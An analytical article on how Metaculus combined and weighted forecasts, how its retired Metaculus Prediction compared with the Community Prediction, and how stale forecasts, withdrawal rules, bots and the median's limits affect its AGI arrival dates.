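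Metaculus doesn't seem to have published how it turned reputation into weight, how it corrected individual forecasts, how far it extremized, or how it combined whole curves on a date question. When a user asked how the Metaculus Prediction worked, an employee who posts as christian recommended a founder's blog post as the best resource. Judging by its title, that post is a primer on the site's scoring rule, and scoring is only the first step in calculating a weight.

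### A yes-or-no example

The invented numbers below show what each step does. Dana gives an event a 90% chance, Eli 70% and Fay 40%. Dana tends to be overconfident, so the model lowers her 90% to 80%. She still has the best track record and gets a weight of 3, while Eli gets 2 and Fay 1. Each stage combines the three forecasts by averaging their log-odds, and the last step multiplies the resulting log-odds by 1.5.

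| Step | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Forecasts as entered, equal weights | 71% |
| After correcting Dana's forecast | 65% |
| With weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 71% |
| After extremizing | 80% |

Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 is the same as raising the odds to the power of 1.5. The 71% in the third row corresponds to odds of about 2.5 to 1, which become 3.9 to 1, or 80%.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If Fay had the best record and Dana the worst, the same forecasts would give a weighted result of 58% and an extremized one of 61%. A model that misjudges who is skilled can therefore make the prediction much less accurate, and past results are a noisy guide to skill. Weights estimated from past data often do worse than equal weights, because errors in the weights reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. Statisticians call this the forecast combination puzzle.

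MetaculR, an add-on for the programming language R, has a real example of extremizing in its *Advanced* guide. On one Metaculus question, the mean of the log-odds gave 73%, and extremizing raised it to 85%. This moved the odds from 2.7:1 to 5.5:1, multiplying the log-odds by about 1.73. The recency-weighted median was 72%, and the unweighted median was 78%. On this question, extremizing moved the forecast about twice as far as recency weighting did, and in the opposite direction.

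Pushing a forecast from 73% to 85% improves its Brier score by 0.05 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.19 if it doesn't. The push therefore improves the average score only if more than 79% of the events with such forecasts happen.

### Why dates are harder to extremize

Extremizing pushes a forecast away from a neutral point. The obvious choice for a yes-or-no question is 50%, but MetaculR lets users set another baseline, such as the roughly 36% of questions that resolved yes in Sevilla's comparison. With a factor of 1.73, an aggregate of 45% falls to 41% if the neutral point is 50%, but rises to 52% if it is 36%.

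Dates have no neutral value to push a forecast away from. There is no basis for treating 2040 as "no information" about AGI and therefore moving a crowd's forecast from 2033 to 2030.

One workaround is to treat every date as its own yes-or-no question, "will AGI arrive before *t*?", and extremize each answer. A neutral point of 50% leaves the median date unchanged. A neutral point of 36% moves the median to the date at which the original curve stood at 44%, which would be roughly a year earlier on the general AI question's June 2026 curve. But if the question is "will AGI arrive after *t*?", the same 36% moves the median later. The choice is arbitrary, and there are no past AGI arrivals to test it against.

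That leaves a narrower curve, on the assumption that the crowd should be more certain than it is. In a reply to a comment on its AI analysis, Metaculus indicated that it extremized forecasts on questions with a continuous range of answers, which include date questions, but it didn't explain how.

### Who could see it

Most readers never saw the Metaculus Prediction on an open question. According to christian, users had to reach a sufficient level on the site and then spend tachyons, the site's currency, to unlock it for each question. The AGI dates that journalists and bloggers quoted therefore normally came from the Community Prediction, even while Metaculus described the Metaculus Prediction as its best estimate.

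The Metaculus Prediction could differ from the Community Prediction without the public knowing. The same conversation concerned a question about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In it, christian said that the Metaculus Prediction was lower than the Community Prediction and offered to send the user the current value in a private message. Anyone else who viewed the page without paying would have seen only the Community Prediction.

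The restriction may have helped by discouraging forecasters from copying the site's best estimate, since copied forecasts would have fed back into both aggregates. It's unclear whether this was the reason for the paywall.

### Was it more accurate?

Usually, by a small margin. These are Brier scores on yes-or-no questions, where lower is better:

| Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
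|---|---|---|
| Simon M, all years, at resolution | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Simon M, July 2018 onwards, at resolution | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Resolved in 2021 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| All questions as of April 2023, over their whole lifetime | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| The same, a tenth of the way through | 0.160 | 0.152 |

The 2021 figures come from the FAQ, where Metaculus still uses them to illustrate the method's accuracy. The last two rows come from the site's public track record and cover about 1,700 questions. Scores of 0.127 and 0.122 are equivalent to being off by 35.6 and 34.9 percentage points on every question, a difference of less than one point.

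One forum post gave much larger figures, claiming that the Metaculus Prediction beat the community's median forecast by 24% on binary questions and 9% on continuous ones between 2015 and 2021. Simon M, whose comparison of aggregation methods came up earlier, objected that he couldn't find any way to slice the data that gave 24%. Over all years, he found gaps of 4–6% in the Brier score, depending on when in a question's life he measured it.

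He also pointed out that the algorithm didn't exist before June 2017. For older questions, Metaculus could only have calculated the algorithm's predictions afterwards, using a model built by people who knew the outcomes. So he looked separately at the period from July 2018 onwards, when the Community Prediction did better on every measure for yes-or-no questions. The gap was negligible at resolution, but over the questions' whole lifetime the Community Prediction scored 0.147 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.156.

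The post's author then explained that the 24% came from a third aggregate, the "Metaculus postdiction", which shows what the current algorithm would have predicted if it had been available when the question closed. The postdiction's average log score was 0.519, which is 24% higher than the community's 0.419. (On this version of the log score, higher is better.) But the postdiction calibrates itself on data from all other questions, including ones that resolved later. Nobody could have had its forecasts at the time, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the Metaculus Prediction performed. A percentage difference between log scores also depends on where the scale puts its zero, so "24% better" is hard to interpret even for the postdiction.

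Simon M's rebuttal was less damaging to the claim about continuous questions. From July 2018 onwards, the Metaculus Prediction still came out ahead on these by 3–5% in the log score, compared with the claimed 9%. It led at resolution, at closing and over the questions' whole lifetime, and the algorithm had not been trained on their answers. This is the best evidence that the method helped on questions of the same type as the AGI ones.

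In the April 2023 scores, the Metaculus Prediction was ahead on yes-or-no questions again. Some of that lead may come from the years before the algorithm existed, since the comparison includes all questions. Later versions of the algorithm may also have been better than the one Simon M examined.

### The record on AI questions

In response to a claim that its AI forecasts were little better than chance, Metaculus scored both aggregates on all its resolved AI questions, of which 64 were yes-or-no and 88 were continuous. For the continuous questions it used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is again better. A forecaster's cumulative curve gives the probability that the answer lies below each possible value, and the CRPS is the average of the Brier scores for those probabilities.

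| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Continuous (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The uninformed forecast is 50% on yes-or-no questions and a flat curve on continuous ones. Both aggregates beat it comfortably on continuous questions. On yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction beat it less convincingly, and the Metaculus Prediction had a clear lead.

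The site's track record in April 2023 showed the Metaculus Prediction with an even bigger lead on yes-or-no questions, at 0.160 against the Community Prediction's 0.210, also for 64 AI questions. The two Community Prediction scores nearly match, but the Metaculus Prediction scores don't. The 0.182 is also the track record's figure for the Metaculus Prediction a tenth of the way through a question's life, when the Community Prediction was at 0.226. That may be a coincidence, or a figure may have come from the wrong setting.

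Whichever number is right, the lead depends on few questions. Seven of the 64 belong to a series on which the track record listed scores of 0.051 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.203 for the Community Prediction. Those seven account for about a third of the overall gap between 0.160 and 0.210. A method that gets one small cluster of related questions right can look much better than it is.

Luck also has a large effect with so few questions. In Metaculus's simulations, a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The gap between the two aggregates should vary less than either score, because both were scored on the same questions, but 64 questions is a small sample.

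The Community Prediction did better on the continuous questions, and also on the log score. In the comments, Metaculus attributed this largely to overconfidence. The crowd's curves were already too narrow on the AI questions where it did worst, and extremizing narrowed them further. The log score penalizes this severely because it can become arbitrarily bad if the true answer falls where the curve is close to zero. CRPS penalizes it less because it can't go above 1 here.

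This matters for the AGI dates because they come from the same kind of question on the same subject. The Metaculus Prediction's good record on yes-or-no AI questions doesn't extend to this kind of question. But the difference between 0.096 and 0.103 is small, and Simon M's figures for continuous questions on all subjects favored the Metaculus Prediction. The 88 questions had resolved by 2023, so they were mostly about the near future, and some were about company strategy, export bans or the popularity of research fields. The record gives no strong reason to prefer either aggregate for a date in the 2030s.

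### Would a few top forecasters do better?

If track records are informative, a simpler method is to use only the best forecasters. Bosse tested this on yes-or-no questions. For each question, he ranked the participants by the reputation they had before it opened, took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and calculated a Community Prediction from their forecasts alone. He compared this with the Community Prediction of everyone else, the normal Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction.

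His data covered 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters each. The top five forecasters did worse than the rest of the crowd. The top ten did better than the rest on questions with few forecasters and worse on popular ones. Even the top 30 had an advantage only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. No group of top forecasters clearly beat the normal Community Prediction, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters these groups did worse on average.

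Dropping the forecasters with the lowest reputations didn't help either. When Bosse removed the bottom 5 to 30, the remaining crowd was slightly less accurate than the full one. He suggests that a low reputation may identify new forecasters rather than bad ones, because everyone starts at −0.5. New forecasters may also make different mistakes from other people, which is useful in a crowd.

The Metaculus Prediction beat these alternatives in most cases, though its advantage may have been smaller on questions with more forecasters. Bosse thought it succeeded because it gave good forecasters more weight without discarding everyone else's information, and because it extremized. His results don't separate the two effects. Sevilla's results suggest that extremizing the Community Prediction alone might have produced much of the improvement.

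The comparison is flawed because the scores cover a question's whole lifetime, and a large crowd supplies new forecasts all the time, while the latest forecast from a group of ten may be months old. One reader suggested that this could explain the entire result. Bosse accepted that the timing might matter and gave the example of ten very good forecasters who meet for a single afternoon. Their forecast might beat the crowd's that day, but the crowd would probably win over two years. His study is therefore weaker evidence about skill than it seems, but it is still useful for choosing between a small group and a crowd, since a site that relies on volunteers can't make its best ones update every week.

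Both AGI questions have far more than 200 forecasters, so the results from yes-or-no questions would favor the full crowd. But only 27 of Bosse's questions had 600 or more forecasters, and he suspected that continuous questions might behave quite differently.

### The hackathon

In 2023, Metaculus announced the winners of its first hackathon, held to celebrate its millionth prediction. It accepted 30 applications and let the participants analyze its complete dataset, including individual forecasts, for the first time. Several winners tried to improve on the site's aggregates.

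Peter Wildeford started with the mean of the log-odds and extremized only certain predictions. His method beat the Metaculus Prediction, which is notable because his is much simpler and, as Metaculus describes it, doesn't weight forecasters by their track records. Extremizing selectively also makes sense given the AI results, where extremizing an overconfident crowd's forecasts made them worse.

Vasily Artyukhov looked for a rule about when to extremize by varying the amount according to how closely forecasts clustered in time. Extremizing more when they were highly clustered helped somewhat. This may be because bursts of forecasts often follow news, and people who have just reacted to news may not have changed their forecasts enough, though this is a guess.

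Javier Prieto and Sarthak Agrawal instead replaced the weights with a score for each forecast, based on its author's reputation, how recent it was, how often the author updated and how large the updates were. This combines the main ideas of the two aggregates. It would also treat someone who revises a little every week differently from someone who forecast once.

Another of Artyukhov's projects addressed the problem that forecasters take years to build a reputation. He reasoned that a good forecaster today should be ahead of where the community will be tomorrow. A measure based on that idea could identify skilled people before their questions resolve. This would be especially useful for AGI, because nobody can have a track record on that question until it resolves. The weakness is that someone who was merely early to a popular mistake would look skilled until the community changed its mind.

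Metaculus announced these results without accuracy figures, so it's hard to say how large the improvements were. It's also easier to beat the Metaculus Prediction on past data than on new questions, as the dispute about the 24% shows. None of the projects replaced the Community Prediction's formula.

### The rewrite and the retirement

In 2024 Metaculus rewrote its entire website and made the code open source. The new site went live in October, after Metaculus had run a forecasting question about the launch date with 20 participants. Metaculus reported that by the end of the year, a third of its code contributors came from outside the company and a dozen organizations had made their own copies of the code.

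The rewrite initially kept the Metaculus Prediction. Shortly before the launch, christian explained in *Updates to Metaculus API* how programmers should adapt software that fetched data from the site. The old system had supplied the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction in two separate fields. The new one would group both under "aggregations" and rename the Community Prediction "recency_weighted". Weeks later, in November 2024, Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction.

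The FAQ gives the month the Metaculus Prediction was retired but not the reason. Metaculus may have decided that the model's accuracy lead, only 0.001 in 2021 by Metaculus's own figures, was too small to justify maintaining something so complicated. It may also have wanted more openness, since the formula was secret on a site whose code anyone can inspect, and the aggregate did little for the public because most visitors couldn't see it. Both explanations are guesses, and the model's clear lead on yes-or-no questions about AI would have been an argument for keeping it.

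Metaculus hasn't announced a public replacement that weights people by performance. But its documentation for programmers lists a fourth method, "single_aggregation", alongside the recency-weighted, unweighted and retired aggregates. Metaculus describes it as a beta version and restricts it to administrators. It isn't clear from the name whether the method uses track records.

Metaculus now compares AI forecasters with two other human standards. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's results and outside research, describes the site's continuous ranking of AI models, which includes baselines for the Community Prediction and for Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their skill. The Pros are ahead of the bots, which have nearly reached the Community Prediction. Selecting skilled people and asking them directly is another way to use track records. It avoids working out weights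 for thousands of volunteers, but it doesn't change the date on the general AI page, which still comes from everyone's forecasts.

### What remains in the Aggregation Explorer

The Metaculus Prediction now appears only in the site's Aggregation Explorer, where readers can compare it with the recency-weighted and unweighted aggregates. A question's downloadable data file contains only the recency-weighted aggregate unless the user requests other methods, according to Metaculus, and it omits some data points by default. Anyone studying the old Metaculus Prediction on an AGI question has to request it by name and turn off the setting that omits data points.

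The old curves may not show what subscribers to the feature saw at the time. Metaculus calls them "a record" of the system's best estimates, which suggests that it stored the values as it went along. But the data service can recalculate aggregates from individual forecasts, for example to include bots, and Metaculus hasn't said whether it ever did this for the Metaculus Prediction.

The difference could matter because Metaculus kept refining the model. If it recomputed a 2021 curve with the 2024 version, the weights would reflect three more years of results, much as the postdiction did. The curve would then show the final algorithm's result for the 2021 forecasts, not the prediction Metaculus calculated in 2021. Someone who saved values from the old data service before October 2024 could find out which happened by comparing them with today's download.

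## Old forecasts, inactive users and withdrawal

If someone forecast on the general AI question in 2021 and never came back, their forecast probably still stands and counts toward the Community Prediction. This can distort the community date because the forecast doesn't reflect the past five years of news and may give some probability to dates that have already passed without AGI.

### Missing the news

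Stale forecasts keep the community date closer to where it was before recent news. This makes the date too late if the news made AGI look closer, and too early if the news made it look further away.

The general AI date has recently moved later and then back earlier. Metaculus showed 4 April 2030 in February 2025, February 2033 in June 2026, and 15 April 2030 in early December 2026. In June 2026, a typical forecast made in February 2025 and never updated would have pulled the community date earlier. By December, that forecast would have been close to the community date again, while a typical forecast left unchanged since June would have pulled the date later.

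Stale forecasts pull the median further when they have more weight and differ more from the rest. Suppose they hold 10% of the weight and give AGI a 30% chance of arriving before some date, while the other forecasts give it 50%. The pooled probability is then 48%, two percentage points lower than without the stale forecasts, which moves the median date several months later on the June 2026 curve.

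### Probability on dates that have passed

The second distortion always makes the date too early. A forecast made in 2021 might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before December 2026. Once December 2026 has come without AGI, that 5% should be moved to later dates. If it isn't, it still counts towards the 50% that defines the median.

The correction is simple. Let *p* be the share of the probability that lies in the past. Given that AGI hasn't arrived yet, the chance that it arrives before a future date *t* is

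(*F*(*t*) − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

The corrected median is the date at which this equals one half, which means that

*F*(*t*) = (1 + *p*) / 2.

If *p* is 5%, the corrected median is the date when the original curve reaches 52.5%. On the June 2026 curve, that would be roughly five to ten months after the uncorrected median.

The value of *p* can be much higher than 5%. The lower quartile of the February 2025 curve was 10 October 2026. If everybody had stopped forecasting in February 2025, the page would still show April 2030 in December 2026, with slightly more than a quarter of the probability in the past. The corrected median would be where the curve reaches about 62.5%, probably around 2033. A crowd that never changed its mind about AI should have moved its date about three years later, just because time had passed.

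Metaculus may later decide that an existing system had already met the criteria, so a forecaster can have a good reason to leave some probability on the recent past. The correction should apply only to probability that the forecaster would no longer defend.

The formula also treats the pooled curve as one person's opinion. Ana, Ben and Carla spread their probability evenly over 2027–2031, 2026–2046 and 2026–2126 respectively. If there is still no AGI at the start of 2029, 23% of the pooled curve's probability is in the past, and the formula moves the median from 2034.3 to 2040.0. If each of them instead corrects their own curve before Metaculus pools the results, the median is only 2036.2.

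The gap comes from Ana, who put half her probability on years in which nothing happened. Correcting the pooled curve cuts her share of the weight from 33% to 22%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result if one of the three views is right and each was equally likely to be right at the start. If Ana corrects her own forecast instead, her weight returns to a full third, with no penalty for her error. The two methods give the same result when everyone has the same share of probability in the past, and they shouldn't differ much when *p* is small.

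### Does Metaculus correct for it?

Metaculus apparently does not remove probability from dates that have already passed. Its FAQ describes how it selects, orders and weights forecasts, and mentions no such step. The weakly general question still showed a 0.1% probability for dates before March 2020, but this is little evidence either way because the site's rules require that much.

Readers can make the correction themselves using the graph on a question's page. When the graph is switched to cumulative probability, hovering over today's date shows *p*, the share of the community's probability that lies before today. The corrected median is the date at which the same curve reaches (1 + *p*)/2.

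Some of the probability on past dates comes from new forecasts. Metaculus's instructions for programmers require each of the 201 values in a submitted curve to exceed the previous one by at least 0.005 percentage points, so a forecaster can't give past dates zero probability. On the weakly general question, this minimum adds up to about 0.14% if the points are evenly spaced, and it moves the median by about a week.

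The sliders can leave much more probability in the past. Suppose a newcomer in December 2026 draws a single symmetrical hump centred on the start of 2030, with a width of one year. About 4% of it lies in the past, because a logistic curve has tails on both sides. The newcomer can fix this by making the left side steeper or adding a second hump, but only after noticing the problem. The recency weights don't help, because they give more weight to new forecasts like this one.

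### How much weight do old forecasts have?

With 1,900 standing forecasts, the e^√*n* weights give the oldest 1,600 less than 3% of the total weight. Even if those 1,600 had a quarter of their probability on dates that have already passed, they would make the median wrong by less than 0.4 percentage points, or about a month.

However, because the weights go by order and not by age, the newest 300 can include some very old forecasts if few people forecast or update. This table assumes 1,900 standing forecasts and a steady number of different people forecasting or updating each month:

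| People per month | Weight of forecasts more than a year old |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04% |
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 2 | 75% |

The drop is steep. At 25 people a month, year-old forecasts hardly matter, while at five a month they hold half of the weight.

Old forecasts seem to have little effect on the median of the general AI question. The question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,900 in early December 2026, a gain of about 18 a month. At that rate, forecasts more than a year old would hold about 7% of the weight even if no existing forecaster ever updated. If those forecasts put a quarter of their probability on dates that have already passed, the median would be two to four months too early. The actual error is smaller because some existing forecasters do update.

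If only a few people a month forecast on the question for a year or two, the community date would mostly reflect what people thought before activity fell.

### Reminders and reaffirming

Metaculus first tried to get people to return to their forecasts. In an early, undated list of new features, it offered reminders for a small fee in tachyons. Users could ask for an email on a chosen date or after a big change in the Community Prediction.

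The same list includes "anti-predicting", which let users remove all their forecasts from a question. After a bug fix, this also removed the question from the user's track record. The flaw in using it to deal with stale forecasts was that people could also use it to hide their mistakes.

Most of the later reminder tools came in 2023. On 14 February, christian announced in *christian's Quick takes* (2023) that users could now reaffirm their forecasts. The site's own notice, *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* (christian, 2023), is dated 25 April, so it may be a later repost.

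Custom notifications followed on 10 March. Users could ask for an alert when the Community Prediction shifted, when new comments appeared, when a question neared its closing date, or at regular intervals during the question's life. On 21 March, Metaculus added ways to filter and sort questions, including by the age of the user's own latest forecast. Reaffirming a forecast sends the question to the bottom of that list.

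Metaculus' *Community Update* (2023) introduced a single setting that alerts users when the Community Prediction moves by at least 10% on any question they have forecast. Metaculus doesn't explain in the update what a 10% move means for a date.

These tools suit short questions better than the AGI ones. A warning before the closing date doesn't help on a question that closes in 2199. Alerts about movements in the Community Prediction work on long questions, but they arrive after other people have changed their forecasts. A forecaster who returns because of an alert sees the new date before reconsidering their old forecast, which probably encourages them to copy it.

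Reaffirming a forecast deals with the first kind of staleness, since the user confirms that it is still their view. But on date questions, it resubmits the whole curve, including any probability on dates that have passed, and gives it the weight of a new forecast. A button lets users reaffirm from a list of questions without opening the question page, so they may never look at the curve.

If the newest 44 forecasters on the general AI question all reaffirmed curves with a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed, the pooled curve would have at least 10% of its probability in the past, because those forecasters hold 40% of the weight. The corrected median would then be the date at which the pooled curve reaches 55%. The displayed date would be roughly one to two years too early, even though all 44 forecasts would count as up to date.

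For a yes-or-no question with a fixed deadline, the equivalent mistake is to leave a forecast at 30% as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. A forecaster can spot this more easily in a single number than in a curve that covers 180 years.

### Withdrawing a forecast

Between mid-2024 and early February 2025, Metaculus added a button for withdrawing a forecast, which suits people who no longer want to keep theirs current. After withdrawing, they stop earning or losing points but keep their earlier scores.

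Metaculus illustrates this with three forecasters on a question that lasts five days:

| Days | Alex | Bailey | Cedar | Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | not joined yet | 70% |
| 2–3 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 4–5 | 80% | withdrawn | 20% | 50% |

When Bailey withdraws at the end of the third day, the Community Prediction falls from 60% to 50%, even though no one has changed their mind. Metaculus uses medians without recency weights in this example, presumably to keep it simple.

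In the example, the event then happens, so Bailey's withdrawal made the Community Prediction worse. On the third day Bailey was earning 5 Baseline points, which compare a forecast with an impartial baseline, and 8 Peer points, which compare it with other people's forecasts. Staying for two more days would have earned Bailey another 10 Baseline points and 16 Peer points. Cedar was losing points every day and would have scored higher by withdrawing.

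This gives people a reason to withdraw forecasts they no longer believe and keep the ones they do, which helps the aggregate reflect current opinion. But it only works on people who still visit the site. Someone who lost interest in 2021 is unlikely to return to withdraw a forecast, especially on a question that may not produce a final score for years.

### Auto-withdrawal and the 18-year wait

To deal with people who never return, Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast if the user doesn't update or reaffirm it within a set share of the question's lifetime, 10% by default. It sends a reminder email first, and users can change the percentage in their account settings. The current FAQ gives no launch date for auto-withdrawal, but an earlier version described only manual withdrawal, so the automatic kind must have come later.

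On a one-year question, Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast that hasn't been updated for about five weeks, which is ten percent of the question's lifetime. The general AI question runs for about 179 years, from August 2020 to December 2199, and ten percent of that is about 18 years.

A forecast from December 2026 would therefore stand until late 2044. On the June 2026 curve, AGI has a better than 75% chance of arriving before then. It's unclear whether auto-withdrawal applies to forecasts that predate the feature. Even if it does, a forecast from the question's opening day wouldn't expire until mid-2038. The default on the weakly general question is also 18 years.

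Changing the percentage doesn't solve this. To make a forecast on the general AI question expire after one year, a user would have to set the percentage to about 0.56%, if the site accepts a value that low. The same setting would withdraw a forecast on a one-year question after two days. People who submit forecasts through software can avoid the problem, because Metaculus lets them give each forecast its own end date.

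Auto-withdrawal has had almost no effect on the AGI dates, unless Metaculus sets a maximum waiting time before it withdraws a forecast. Metaculus mentions no maximum in its FAQ or its documentation for programmers, though there could be one in the website's code. Readers could also check the question's downloadable data. If Metaculus withdrew neglected forecasts after a year, for example, there should be far fewer than 1,900 standing forecasts.

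### Should Metaculus delete old forecasts?

An old forecast can still reflect the forecaster's current view. Someone who thought carefully in 2021 and put their median in 2030 may have seen nothing since then to change their mind, and their date would be very close to the community date on the page in December 2026. If they click to reaffirm, Metaculus counts the same curve as new. Deleting it because they didn't click would discard a considered forecast.

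Deleting old forecasts would also shrink the effective sample by more than their share of the weight. Suppose Metaculus kept only the newest 300 forecasts on the general AI question. The other 1,600 hold less than 3% of the weight, but without them Metaculus would number the remaining forecasts from 1 to 300, and the e^√*n* weights fall more steeply in a smaller crowd. About 22 people would hold half of the weight, down from 59. The Community Prediction would be about as noisy as a plain average of 63 independent forecasts, compared with about 170 now.

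The remaining forecasters would be those who update often. They may be better informed, but they may also be more excited about AI than people who forecast once and moved on. The best forecasters are also not always the most up to date. In February 2023 the site had aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions, too many for anyone to keep up with.

A reader of *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* suspected that the top forecasters' predictions were often stale, and proposed a way to separate skill from staleness. The test would look only at moments when many people had updated within the past few days, and compare the best *n* of them with the whole group and with the group minus those *n*. It would require at least 10*n* updates in that period, so comparing the top ten would need 100. If the best forecasters did clearly better, that would suggest that staleness had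 been hiding their skill, and that deleting their old forecasts would lose something valuable.

When a standing forecast puts probability on dates that have passed, Metaculus could rescale it so that all of its probability lies in the future, without changing the forecaster's relative judgments about future dates. This would be better than deletion because it would keep the forecast without requiring the forecaster to return to the site. Metaculus would need an exception for people who think an existing system may already have met the criteria. Rescaling wouldn't account for news that came out after a forecast was made, but the recency weights already deal with most of that problem while enough people are forecasting.

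### Bots

A bot can update its forecast every day without losing interest. Many bots forecast on Metaculus, including in tournaments for AI systems. Metaculus excludes their forecasts from all aggregates by default, and the sidebar indicates when an aggregate includes them.

Without this rule, bots could easily take over the Community Prediction. Sixty bots that updated daily would always occupy most of the newest places on the general AI question and hold about half of the weight. If many of them used the same model, they would probably make similar mistakes, so their 60 forecasts might contain little more information than one. Bots could also copy the current community date from the page and submit it as their own forecast, which would make it harder for people to move that date.

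Accuracy is a weaker reason to exclude bots than it used to be. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd on ForecastBench, a benchmark independent of Metaculus, in the year to October 2025. AI models have improved a lot since then. Giving bots a limited role, such as a fixed combined share of the weight, might make the Community Prediction more accurate and keep it current in quiet periods.

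It would also change what the date means, since AI systems would be helping to forecast their own successors. The present rule doesn't completely prevent this, because a person who asks a chatbot when AGI will arrive and enters its answer by hand counts as a human forecaster, and the answer gets the full weight of a new forecast.

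## What the median leaves out of the distribution

In February 2025, Metaculus summarized the pooled curve on the general AI question with four numbers: a lower quartile of 10 October 2026, a median of 4 April 2030, an upper quartile of 18 April 2038, and 1.7% of the probability after 25 December 2199. Quoting the forecast as "2030" gives only the year of the median and leaves out the other three numbers.

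The crowd gave AGI a one in four chance of arriving within about 20 months, and the same chance of taking more than 13 years. It also put the chance of AGI before 2029 at a little over 40%. An official who wanted safety rules in place by then might have relaxed on hearing only the median, 2030.

The quartiles also show how the chance of AGI in any one year changes if it keeps not arriving. Between October 2026 and April 2030, for example, the probability that AGI is still to come falls from 75% to 50%. A steady yearly chance of 11% would produce that fall. The same sum for each period gives:

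| Period | Share of the probability | Yearly chance if AGI hasn't arrived yet |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to October 2026 | 25% | 16% |
| October 2026 to April 2030 | 25% | 11% |
| April 2030 to April 2038 | 25% | 8% |
| April 2038 to December 2199 | 23.3% | under 2% |
| Later or never | 1.7% | |

The first row assumes that the crowd put almost nothing on dates before February 2025.

On this curve, the yearly chance of AGI is highest at the start and declines from there, though someone who hears only "2030" could easily imagine it peaking around that year. The decline makes sense for a crowd that mixes people who expect AGI soon with people who expect it late or never. Each year without AGI is evidence against the first group's forecasts, so the second group's low yearly chances come to dominate.

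The question was still open in early December 2026, after the forecast's lower-quartile date had passed. This is little evidence against the forecast, which gave a 25% chance of AGI by that date.

### Mode, median and mean

On a symmetrical curve with a single peak, the most likely date (the mode), the median and the mean are the same. The February 2025 curve was far from symmetrical, with its upper quartile 8.0 years after the median and its lower quartile 3.5 years before it.

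Forecasts of when something will first happen often have a long tail of late dates. AGI can't arrive much sooner than today, but it can arrive arbitrarily late, and the question's range lets unsure forecasters spread their probability over 175 years.

The axis may add to the skew. On Longterm Wiki's copy of a Metaculus list page, the labels under the weakly general AI curve are 2024, 2027, 2030, 2036, 2042, 2055, 2074, 2096, 2141 and 2200. If they are evenly spaced, the three years from 2024 to 2027 take up as much room as the 59 years from 2141 to 2200. A hump that looks symmetrical on such an axis has a long tail of late dates in calendar time. Its peak on the screen may also fall later than the most probable year, because the same width covers more years further to the right.

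Metaculus doesn't list the mode or the mean in its table, but a textbook curve can stand in for the real one. Counting from mid-February 2025, the quartiles and the median are waits of 1.7, 5.1 and 13.2 years. Each is about three times the one before, which is roughly the pattern of a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal curve. A lognormal curve fitted to these waits has these three "centres":

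- a mode in the middle of 2025
- a median in April 2030
- a mean in late 2041.

The fit is decent but not exact. It leaves 1.1% of the probability after 2199, where Metaculus showed 1.7%. The mode is the least certain of the three figures, since the real curve combines many people's forecasts and could well have peaked in 2026 or 2027. An early peak is likely in any case, because the probability per year averaged up to 15 percentage points before October 2026, then about 7 until April 2030, and about 3 over the following eight years. So 2030 was probably not the crowd's most likely year, or even close to it.

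The mean is much harder to pin down, because the four numbers don't determine where the 23.3% between 2038 and 2199 lies. If all of it fell just after April 2038, and everything else were as early as the table allows, the mean would be in late 2032. If all of it fell in 2199, and everything else were as late as possible, the mean would be in late 2073. Both figures put the last 1.7% at the end of the range, so they leave out the added uncertainty of choosing a date for "never". Two curves with the same median and quartiles can therefore have means 41 years apart. The difference would come entirely from how forecasters shaped their curves, mostly in a distant period that few of them can have thought much about.

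The median avoids this trouble because it doesn't depend on how far away the other dates are, but it can therefore miss real changes. On the weakly general AI question, the median moved 13 days earlier in the summer of 2025, from 2 May 2027 on a Metaculus page from July to 19 April 2027 on one from 31 August. Over the same period, the lower quartile moved 12 days later, the upper quartile moved 27 days later, and the probability of a date after 2200 rose from 1.5% to 2.3%. If those extra 0.8 percentage points came from dates near the median, they made the mean about 1.4 years later. These changes are small and may be noise. Still, a reader who saw only the median would have concluded that the crowd expected AGI slightly sooner, when most of the curve had moved later.

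### How far one percentage point moves the date

The median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, so a simple rule gives how far it moves when opinion changes. Let *F* be the pooled cumulative curve, *f* its density and *m* its median, so that *F*(*m*) = ½. Suppose forecasters move a small amount of probability, Δ*p*, from dates before *m* to dates well after it.

The curve at *m* then drops to ½ − Δ*p*. To find the new median, we have to go further along until the curve has risen by Δ*p* again. Over a short distance *δ* it rises by about *f*(*m*) × *δ*, so

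*δ* ≈ Δ*p* / *f*(*m*).

For a given change in the forecast, the median date shifts more when the probability density around it is low. If forecasters move some probability from before the median to after it, the date becomes later by the same amount whether that probability goes to 2040 or to "never". Moving the same amount of probability the other way makes the date earlier by about as much.

The quartiles give a rough estimate of *f*(*m*). In February 2025, 25 percentage points of probability fell in the 42 months before the median, an average of 1.7 months per point. The next 25 points covered the 96 months after it, an average of 3.9 months per point.

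These are averages over long stretches, while the rule uses the density at the median. If the curve falls steadily through this part of the range, its height at the median is below the early side's average and above the late side's, so the true value is between 1.7 and 3.9 months. The lognormal stand-in gives 2.4. A real pooled curve can also have bumps, and if it dips at the median, one point could correspond to many more months than either average gives.

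The rule also gets worse as the change gets larger, because the density doesn't stay the same along the way:

| Probability moved across the median | Date moves earlier by | Date moves later by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 5 points | 11 months | 13 months |
| 10 points | 20 months | 29 months |
| 25 points | 42 months | 96 months |

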